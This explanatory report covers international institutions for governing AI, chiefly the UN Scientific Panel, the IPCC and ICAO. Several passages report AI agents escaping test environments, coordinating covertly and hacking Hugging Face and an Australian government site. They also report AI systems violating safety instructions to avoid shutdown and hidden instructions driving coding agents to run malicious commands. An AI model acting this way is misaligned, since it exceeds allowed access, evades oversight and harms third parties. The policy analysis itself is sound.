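# International Institutions for Governing AI: Their Functions, Their Founding and the Disciplines They Need

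## Why governments consider international institutions for AI

An international institution is a lasting arrangement among states, with agreed rules and usually a staff. Examples are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for air travel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. Since 2018 scholars and some governments have proposed comparable bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), and the United Nations has now founded two, as *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes. Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023, and in 2024 all 193 member states committed themselves to closer cooperation on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue in which every country can give its views.

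Government interest in AI has grown quickly. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an additional institution for the most capable models, in a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers are, supported the call, though their reasons differ. President Trump told the Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme", as Roytburg reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times'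 *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

### Basic terms

A proposal for an "institution" can refer to very different bodies. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), uses the term for formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization; small secretariats that look after a single treaty; and informal groups of states, such as the G7.

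A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states which accept it under international law. Soft law covers declarations, principles and commitments without legal force. The difference is partly one of degree. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) adopts a finer scale from the scholars Abbott and Snidal, based on how precise a rule is, how strongly it obliges, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it. On that scale, a treaty that only obliged its parties to "keep AI safe", with no court or agency to interpret and apply it, would be binding but still soft in its precision and its lack of third-party authority.

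Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of models it covers keeps changing. Regulators often look for a measurable proxy, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years. Part of the fall comes from algorithms that need fewer operations, so models with the capabilities a legal threshold was written to cover gradually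 drop below it.

In multidisciplinary work each discipline contributes its own part, while in interdisciplinary work several disciplines produce one shared analysis. Suppose a treaty forbids models that give "substantial help" in making a biological weapon. A multidisciplinary report would have a lawyer's chapter on the ban and a computer scientist's chapter on testing. The work becomes interdisciplinary when the two decide together which test result counts as substantial help, so that an inspector could apply the rule. Erdélyi and Goldsmith, who come from law and computer science respectively, think the lack of such work is already visible. They write that some early court decisions on AI reflected a complete lack of technological expertise.

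### The argument for international action

Most versions of the argument rest on four claims:

1. Harm from AI crosses borders.
2. Safety is partly a public good, so firms and states supply too little of it.
3. Competition discourages caution.
4. No single state can see or govern the whole field.

Until recently, the evidence that AI could cause harm across borders was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI, an American company, broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and reached material that was not public, as Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More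 Powerful* (2026) reported from Reuters. Six years earlier, Erdélyi and Goldsmith had written that lawmakers generally have limited ability and willingness to control how their decisions affect other countries, and that when several states regulate the same conduct, their rules tend to conflict.

Sceptics answer that states can reach foreign companies without any new institution. A large market can set conditions for entry, and firms may then change their products everywhere, an effect known as the "Brussels effect" when European Union rules cause it. A state can also withhold something that developers need, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands do when they restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Liability for damage also gives companies a reason to prevent it. This is a good answer for ordinary harms, because a company that wants Australian customers has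 something to lose in an Australian court. But all these tools depend on leverage, and a small state with few customers and no chip industry has little. Liability also requires an identifiable defendant with enough money to pay, and a foreign court willing to enforce the judgment. Damages are paid only after the event, so liability is weakest for the very large accidents that most worry advocates of international action.

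Economists call something a public good when it is hard to stop anyone from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. One example is a published method for detecting whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The inventor bears the whole cost while every other developer benefits, so too few people work on such methods. Ho and colleagues give this as a reason for pooling money and researchers internationally. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether AI safety as a whole is a public good, drawing on lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

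Much of AI safety is an ordinary private good, which the market provides without help because customers pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data secret, and the developer keeps the revenue. Some experts also object that cooperating on AI with a geopolitical rival poses unacceptable security risks, a view that *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) takes as its starting point. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) partly answers this objection by noting that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and that Boeing and Airbus collaborate on aviation safety information and standards even though they compete for every order. The case for international cooperation therefore holds for only some of what companies label safety, chiefly test methods,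 accident reports and protection for people who are neither buyer nor seller.

As for competition, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the mechanism. A state with laxer rules may gain an edge in developing AI. Others see this and loosen theirs, and all of them may end up with less regulation than each would have chosen if the rest had held firm. Something similar can happen between companies. As Roytburg reported, Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, urged his industry in an essay of 12 September 2026 to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the call, though Stokel-Walker notes that the supporters stopped short of helping to work out the details. Executives who believe in slowing down but want everyone to slow down together are behaving as the theory predicts. (So, admittedly,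 would market leaders who hoped to hold back their rivals.)

Others dispute the danger or the remedy. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Trump said he would not "stifle growth" and claimed that his administration already had criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. In the same month he gathered leading executives, who signed an agreement that relies mostly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Self-regulation is quick, and the people who write the rules understand the technology. But it most disadvantages signatories that keep their promises while others break them, and it does not bind developers who never signed. A national government could force companies at home to comply, but not the foreign competitors that put pressure on them. Whether mutual restraint between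 states would work better depends on what each state expects the others to do, which game theorists can model numerically.

A handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe do most AI development, and they operate across many jurisdictions. Most governments therefore have neither legal authority over the developers nor first-hand evidence about the models. "No leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone," Amodei told the Security Council in September 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the same meeting that individual countries cannot contain the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

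But concentration can also support the opposite conclusion. If a few states host nearly all the developers, data centres and chip supply chain, they could govern nearly everything between them. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in autumn 2026, and several governments would stop at about that point. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy representative wanted states to decide on controls at the national level, as Shang and Tan reported for Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). However, a deal between two powers gives other countries neither evidence nor a say, though they bear some of the risk, and today's concentration may not last if training costs keep falling. Neither point shows that the whole world must act at once, and Ho and colleagues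 allow that small groups of frontier states may have to handle urgent risks first.

Someone could accept all four claims and still not want a new organisation. Maas and Villalobos distinguish five approaches to governing AI across borders, and only two involve founding one. The others are to rely on the foreign effects of national rules, to apply existing international law as it stands, and to adapt existing institutions. Many international lawyers favour applying the law as it stands, because human rights law, the law of armed conflict and the rules on state responsibility apply regardless of the technology used. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is closer to adaptation, since it recommends integrating existing resources around the UN, with the scientific panel in a coordinating role. Many initiatives could be integrated. Tallberg and colleagues cite a count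 by the Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, in which international organisations started 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021 and national authorities started 154. Tallberg and colleagues found no central body among them.

A new institution could also do damage. Howard, one of the critics in Maas and Villalobos's review, argues that central control over frontier models would favour companies that are already powerful and anyone willing to steal a model. This objection to controlling who may build or use a model is much weaker against a body that writes scientific reports or passes on warnings, so each function of a proposed institution needs its own justification.

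### How scholars classify the proposals

Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, each with precedents and critics:

- Scientific consensus-building: experts summarise the evidence for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. Almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and critics doubt that AI research is ready for the same treatment.
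- Political consensus-building and norm-setting: states talk and agree on informal norms, as in the G20. Wide membership makes this slow and can reduce the result to the lowest common denominator.
- Coordination of policy and regulation: a body aligns national rules and helps states to apply them. ICAO is a common example. Standards may arrive too late for a technology that moves this fast.
- Enforcement of standards or restrictions: a body monitors, inspects, licenses or bans. Most of these proposals invoke the IAEA, which dates from 1957 but gained its stronger verification powers only in 1997.
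- Stabilisation and emergency response: a body gives early warning and coordinates the reaction, somewhat as the Financial Stability Board watches for weaknesses in the financial system. It might act too slowly once a dangerous system is already in use.
- International joint research: states pool laboratories and money, as at CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Such a project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.
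- Distribution of benefits and access: a body brings a technology to those who lack it, as Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, does with vaccines. With AI it might spread dangerous capabilities too.

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, began with eight functions, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four hypothetical institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to societies that the market serves poorly. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and access to models they need for safety research. Ho and colleagues do not claim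 that this grouping is the best.

Both schemes reduce, with some forcing, to five functions.

| Function | Maas and Villalobos | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Set rules | Political consensus-building and norm-setting; coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Inspect | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in its monitoring role |
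| Respond to incidents | Stabilisation and emergency response | No separate institution |
| Share research and benefits | International joint research; distribution of benefits and access | AI Safety Project; Frontier AI Collaborative |

The schemes differ most over inspection and incidents. Ho and colleagues assign rule-setting and monitoring to one institution, while Maas and Villalobos separate them, which makes it easier to see that they attract different criticisms. People worry that setting standards will be slow, but they doubt that states would ever accept inspection, or that AI resembles nuclear material closely enough for IAEA methods to work. The 2023 literature barely covers incident response. Ho and colleagues come closest, suggesting that the Collaborative could use its own models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and Maas and Villalobos found few proposals of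 this kind to review. After the events at Hugging Face and in Australia, this looks like the largest gap in the early proposals.

### The position in December 2026

Of the five functions, only assessment has a dedicated UN body at work. Its scientific panel published a second thematic brief on 22 November, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Rule-setting is scattered across several organisations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, have adopted principles, and private standards organisations write technical norms, but no body sets binding safety standards for frontier models worldwide. Sharing has hardly begun. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at a summit in Barbados in November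 proposed regional pools of AI chips. A World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization led by China started in July with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026). No international body inspects frontier developers or coordinates the response to an AI emergency. *Global Governance of AI*, a survey that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, produced before the panel began work, lists no existing initiative for either task, and the later deal between the United States and China covers only those two countries. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that states still had to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A day earlier, in Barbados, he had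 given them a year to develop a framework with independent oversight.

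## How expert panels assess the science for governments

The members of an expert panel read the published research on a subject, decide how far to trust it, and tell governments where researchers agree, where they disagree and what nobody yet knows. The panel runs no experiments of its own. Such panels exist for climate change and biodiversity, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol use others for advice on the ozone layer. The UN Scientific Panel is similar, but governments have far less say over what it publishes.

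### The climate panel

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member governments and a small secretariat, and its authors work without pay. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how people and ecosystems can adapt, and Working Group III covers ways to cut emissions. Each group writes its own report, and a synthesis report combines them.

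Every working group report goes through the same stages:

1. Governments set the scope. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and member governments agree on it before anyone writes a chapter.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau, a committee of scientists whom governments elect, chooses among the nominees for expertise and for a balance of regions and gender.
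3. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors must answer every comment, and review editors check that they do. Working Group I had 234 authors for its 2021 report and received more than 78,000 comments.
4. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates go through the text on a screen until nobody objects to a sentence, then move to the next. Authors sit in the room and can reject wording that their chapters do not support. The much longer chapters need only "acceptance", for which delegates do not debate individual lines.

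The assessments also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%, so a delegate who wants to weaken "very likely" has to argue that the probability is below 90%.

A full assessment cycle of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The sixth cycle took longer, from 2015 to 2023, partly because of the pandemic.

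Many of the public disputes have arisen at the approval stage. In Madrid in 1995, a draft described the human influence on the climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and after long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". In Berlin in 2014, governments cut figures showing emissions by country income group from Working Group III's summary, because some feared that others would use the groupings against them in climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report. Governments did not insert a claim that the authors thought false in either case, but they did change the summary, which is the part that ministers read.

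At meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on when the seventh cycle's reports should appear. Many wanted them in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others, including India and Saudi Arabia, said that this would rush the work. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But approval gives governments a text that they cannot easily disown, because their own delegates agreed to every sentence.

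The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, copied most of this procedure, including line-by-line approval. It publishes separate assessments of narrower subjects, such as pollinators, and each takes about three years. It also draws on indigenous and local knowledge, which rarely appears in scientific journals. Its best-known finding, that around a million species face extinction, appeared in 2019 in a summary that governments had approved.

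### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which member states adopted without a vote. It provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Each year they must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it can describe the effects of a policy but should not tell governments to adopt it. They may also produce thematic briefs whenever they see fit. The mandate excludes military AI.

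According to the UN's *FAQ*, an open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat. The Secretary-General recommended 40 names, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February 2026. The UN record of the meeting lists 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states cast no vote. The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the member Russia had nominated, who had a managing role in a large state-owned bank, according to the Ukrainian representative. The United States and China each have two nationals on the Panel.

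Governments neither set the outline nor approve the text. Oweke recalls that their role was contentious during the negotiations. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and governance and to have more influence over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government pressure. But member states agreed to keep the Panel at a distance from the UN's own agencies, which compete for mandates and shrinking donations. They did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the Panel's secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies, but the people who helped with drafting answer to the Panel on content, and the Panel's findings need no UN approval.

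The resolution also does not say how the UN Scientific Panel's members take decisions, who reviews a draft or what happens when members disagree. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments settles such rules. For the Panel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text instead. After the appointment vote, Britain's representative urged the 40 members to agree on how they would use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the result. Such an agreement matters more for the Panel than it would for the IPCC, because governments do not review the Panel's reports before publication.

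### What the preliminary report found

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They then met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published the resulting preliminary report on 1 July. Its central warning is that safeguards are falling behind what AI can do. It also finds that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to regulate AI well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

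The findings fall into seven domains:

- AI science and trajectories: On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best models went from 36% correct in 2023 to around 95%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, top scores rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.
- Science, health, education and agriculture: AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, where an existing care network could treat those who needed it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot raised scores in practice sessions by 48%, and a tutoring system built around guided hints raised them by 127%. The students with the ordinary chatbot underperformed when researchers tested them later.
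- Economy: American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw employment fall by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Forecasts of AI's contribution to growth differ by a factor of ten.
- Security, systems and environment: Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got AI coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Defenders gain too. With the help of advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.
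- Human rights, information and democracy: Further training of a finished model can make it up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuade people as well as true ones do.
- Culture, autonomy and child safety: People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise models for only a small fraction of them. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.
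- Management, governance and reliability: More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to company codes, and hardly anyone measures whether they work.

The evidence behind these numbers varies considerably in strength. The Turkish trial was randomised, so the difference can be attributed to the software. The figures of 84% and 51% are the top of a range and describe what is possible rather than what is usual. The American employment figure might reflect AI, but other things also affect the hiring of young people, and the Panel warns that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs with other causes.

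The Panel also reports how concentrated AI development is. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. These companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

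The Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement. Where studies conflict, as on employment, the preliminary report sets their results side by side. A closing chapter lists areas in which the Panel could not draw confident conclusions, including how much AI would help a terrorist group build a biological weapon and whether productivity gains in single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy. Disagreement among the 40 members is harder to see. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, but the report does not name dissenters or mark the passages on which members differed, so an outsider cannot tell which sentences have the support of all 40.

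Salvaggio (2026), an outside critic, objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the Panel's definition describes AI as systems that perceive, learn and act, and leaves out the people who design and train them. He traces this drift through successive official definitions. The OECD's 2019 version, for example, mentioned "human-defined objectives", a phrase it dropped in 2023. Salvaggio is right that such a definition is a political choice, however neutral it sounds, since laws often copy definitions word for word. But he overstates how far the omission shapes the rest of the text. The Panel attributes decisions about training data, safeguards and release to private firms. It also says that harm to public debate comes mainly from design and deployment, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes with approval.

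### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs a separate assessment that began earlier. He explains in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that thirty countries and representatives of the EU and the UN commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He names the IPCC as its inspiration. According to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, the full report came out in January 2025, after an interim version and shortly before the next summit in France. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues published the second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026.

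More than 100 experts contributed to that edition. The participating governments and organisations nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final content. The British government provides the secretariat. The report has a narrower subject than the UN Scientific Panel's, because it deals only with general-purpose AI. It covers what such systems can do, what risks they create and how developers and governments can manage those risks. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. It does not assess what AI can do for farming or schools.

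Agreement between the UN Scientific Panel and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two assessments are not fully independent. Both involve Bengio, and the panel takes the idea of the evidence dilemma from the report and cites the report for several of its claims about deception and testing. A government that reads the same warning in both should count it as little more than one warning. The overlap did help the panel, which had four months to write its first report and could build on an existing literature review.

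The four bodies compare as follows.

| Body | Who sets the scope | Who chooses the authors | Governments' role in the text | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Member governments | Bureau, mostly from government nominees | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | Every six to seven years |
| IPBES | Member governments | Its expert panel, mostly from government nominees | Review drafts and approve the summary line by line | About three years per assessment |
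| UN Scientific Panel | The members, within the resolution | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | None | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers, within the summit's mandate | The chair | Their nominees comment on drafts | Roughly yearly, with updates in between |

### Credibility and political legitimacy

Oweke describes the design of expert panels as a balance between credibility and legitimacy. A panel is credible if its methods are rigorous and its members are free to publish findings that governments dislike. It is legitimate if governments see it as representative and responsive to their concerns. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but with too little, ministers may feel no obligation to read the panel's reports, even if they are accurate.

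On paper, the UN Scientific Panel chose credibility and sought legitimacy through its membership of 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. The appointment vote suggests that this worked for most governments but not for the United States, whose government is not committed to anything by the Panel's two American members. The United States matters most because it has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and most of the companies whose models the Panel has to assess.

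Publishing the first report without government approval was probably the better choice. The United States objected to the Panel's existence, not to the wording of a draft, and a procedure that needs consensus would have given both it and China, the other frontier power, a veto over every sentence. Approval is also most useful when negotiators are about to base a treaty on the text, as they do in climate policy, and no treaty on frontier AI is near that stage. Approval might have drawn the United States into the process, and American regulators would have taken the text more seriously if American delegates had accepted it line by line. A panel whose findings were the basis for binding limits on AI developers would need more government backing than this one had.

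Governments' remaining influence over the Panel is their power to end or change its mandate. The resolution allows the General Assembly to decide on the Panel's future when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the Panel arose. That review is due in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The members' terms run until February 2029. A panel that depends on renewal after its second report has some reason to avoid offending the governments that decide on it, even though nobody may edit its text.

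Pressure can also come from industry. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, by the Council on Foreign Relations' count, and critics have accused some of those firms of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. There is a reasonable case for including such members, because industry builds nearly all the leading models and a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how those models work. The IPCC has used authors from oil companies for similar reasons. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which studied the IPCC and five other institutions, listed scientific consensus on AI risks as one of the things international governance should provide, so at least one large firm favours this kind of assessment.

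An employee can seldom share unpublished test results, the most valuable thing an insider knows, without the employer's consent. The Panel then gets the conflict of interest but only part of the benefit. The four employees cannot outvote the other 36 members, but because the Panel works by broad consensus, they could soften a paragraph without a majority. No evidence shows that they have done so, and the preliminary report is critical of their employers, stating that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

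In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel also had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The Panel depends on donations because the resolution gave it no new money. In its first report, the Panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public. Members must also disclose their interests and keep the disclosures up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them or specify which interests would disqualify a member or who would judge.

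The IPCC faced a similar problem in 2010, after readers discovered that its 2007 report wrongly said Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The mistake was one sentence in a volume of nearly a thousand pages, but it did lasting damage to the IPCC's reputation. An outside review by the world's science academies recommended a stricter policy on conflicts of interest, which the IPCC adopted the next year. The UN Scientific Panel could adopt and publish such a policy without any government's approval.

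The Panel has also come close to the limits of what counts as "non-prescriptive". In its governance chapter, it calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option". That may well be true, but it is awkward for a UN body to suggest a larger role for the UN, particularly when the main objection to the Panel is overreach. The co-chairs have been blunter than the report. At its launch, Ressa said that humanity would "fail to realize the gains" of AI on its present course (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). IPCC chairs have also made strong public statements, but they could point to a summary that every government had approved.

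### Whether a yearly report can keep pace

One measure in the preliminary report shows how quickly assessments need to be updated. Researchers at the evaluation group METR estimate the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to the Panel's summary, this length has been doubling every four to seven months, which means it grows by a factor of between 3.3 and 8 in a year. Over six years, the shorter end of an IPCC cycle, even the slower rate gives a factor of more than 1,200. An IPCC-style timetable is therefore far too slow for this kind of finding, and even with yearly reports, the figures in one would be several times too low by the time the next appeared.

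The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI faced an early test in 2026. In its preliminary report on 1 July, it warned that AI systems had violated safety instructions in laboratory settings to avoid being shut down. Later that month, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The next annual report was not due until the Global Dialogue in May 2027, so the Panel used its power to issue a thematic brief, which appeared on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes the incident as a combination of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could reliably control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

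Two months from an incident to an assessment by 40 people on several continents is fast by the standards of international science, but Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders would have it at the General Assembly. Even the preliminary report shows some signs of haste. Its summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945", but the chapter on the economy gives the year as 1940 and limits the figure to the United States. This slip is minor, but a second round of review usually catches such mistakes, and the glacier error shows that a more serious one can do a lot of harm.

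Much of the Panel's subject does not change from month to month. The languages that AI serves badly, the countries without computing power and the effect of chatbots on learning can wait for a yearly report, and would benefit from the longer review that IPBES gives its assessments. Model capabilities and incidents need briefs between yearly reports that state explicitly how thoroughly outsiders have checked them. The International AI Safety Report adopted a similar arrangement, adding two short updates in autumn 2025 because a year between editions had proved too long.

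The Panel also has limited access to information about AI models, and faster publication would not change that. Under the resolution, the Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it does not test models and has no right to see developers' internal results. Academic studies often describe models that companies have already replaced, and developers decide how much to reveal about the newest ones. The preliminary report notes that independent assessors of closed models can use one promising technique, which looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, only if developers give them deeper access.

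## How international bodies set common rules and get states to apply them

Expert panels can advise governments, but they cannot oblige anyone to act. For a rule to bind companies, an international body usually has to agree on it, each government has to write it into national law, and a national regulator has to apply it. The rule can fail at any of these steps, for example when a government passes the law but hires no inspectors. ICAO, the aviation body, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, both address this problem by examining what governments do after a rule has been agreed, though only ICAO is backed by a treaty.

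### Aviation standards

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that founded ICAO, leaves technical detail to its annexes. ICAO's Council, a body of elected member states, can change the annexes by a two-thirds vote. The new text takes effect unless a majority of all member states object, and no parliament has to ratify it. The annexes contain standards, which states should follow, and recommended practices, which are optional.

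A state that cannot or will not follow a standard has to tell ICAO, which is known as filing a difference. It has 60 days to do so after the Council adopts an amendment, and ICAO then informs every other state. If the state's rules fall below the ICAO minimum, other states need not recognise its certificates and licences, as Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company, explains. For instance, they may turn away its pilots if it sets lower medical requirements for them.

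Letting states report differences from the standards keeps reluctant states inside the system, but it depends on honest reporting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls ICAO standards "presumptively binding", so a state that has filed no differences should be complying, but often nobody had checked. Earlier audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and reporting their differences, according to a GlobalSpec summary of an ICAO manual. By the end of 2024, over 60% of audited states had one, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

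ICAO began these audits in 1999 and has since covered 187 states. Its auditors examine the national regulator and leave the airlines to that regulator. They work through a list of standard questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, on matters such as whether inspectors have a legal right to board aircraft and whether anyone keeps records of their training. The score is the share of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer:

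effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state that satisfies 480 of 700 applicable questions scores 68.6%, which is about the world average. Among the 159 states for which ICAO has ten years of data, the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. Laws improved more than enforcement did. In West and Central Africa, the score for basic aviation legislation rose from 68% to 83%, while the score for resolving known safety problems rose from 29% to 36%.

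When ICAO audited states again, scores rose in 50 cases, by 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by 15 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that the audits work. They may well work, but 44% of repeat audits had worse results, and there is no comparison group of states that ICAO did not audit. ICAO also cites the long fall in fatal accidents. It compares the actual numbers with a projection that holds the accident rate at its lowest level from before the audits, so the gap includes the effect of all later improvements in engines, navigation and training, which ICAO acknowledges contributed.

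ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, and most of the pressure on a failing regulator comes from states with large markets, above all the United States. The FAA runs its own assessments of countries against ICAO standards. Under its *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if its aviation authority licenses and oversees airlines as ICAO requires, and in Category 2 if it does not, perhaps because it lacks the necessary laws or trained staff. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that when the FAA moved Costa Rica to Category 2, Costa Rican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023, and FAA auditors completed another assessment there in August 2026, according to LatinNews' *In brief* (2026). The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed Bangladesh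 and six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2 in April 2025.

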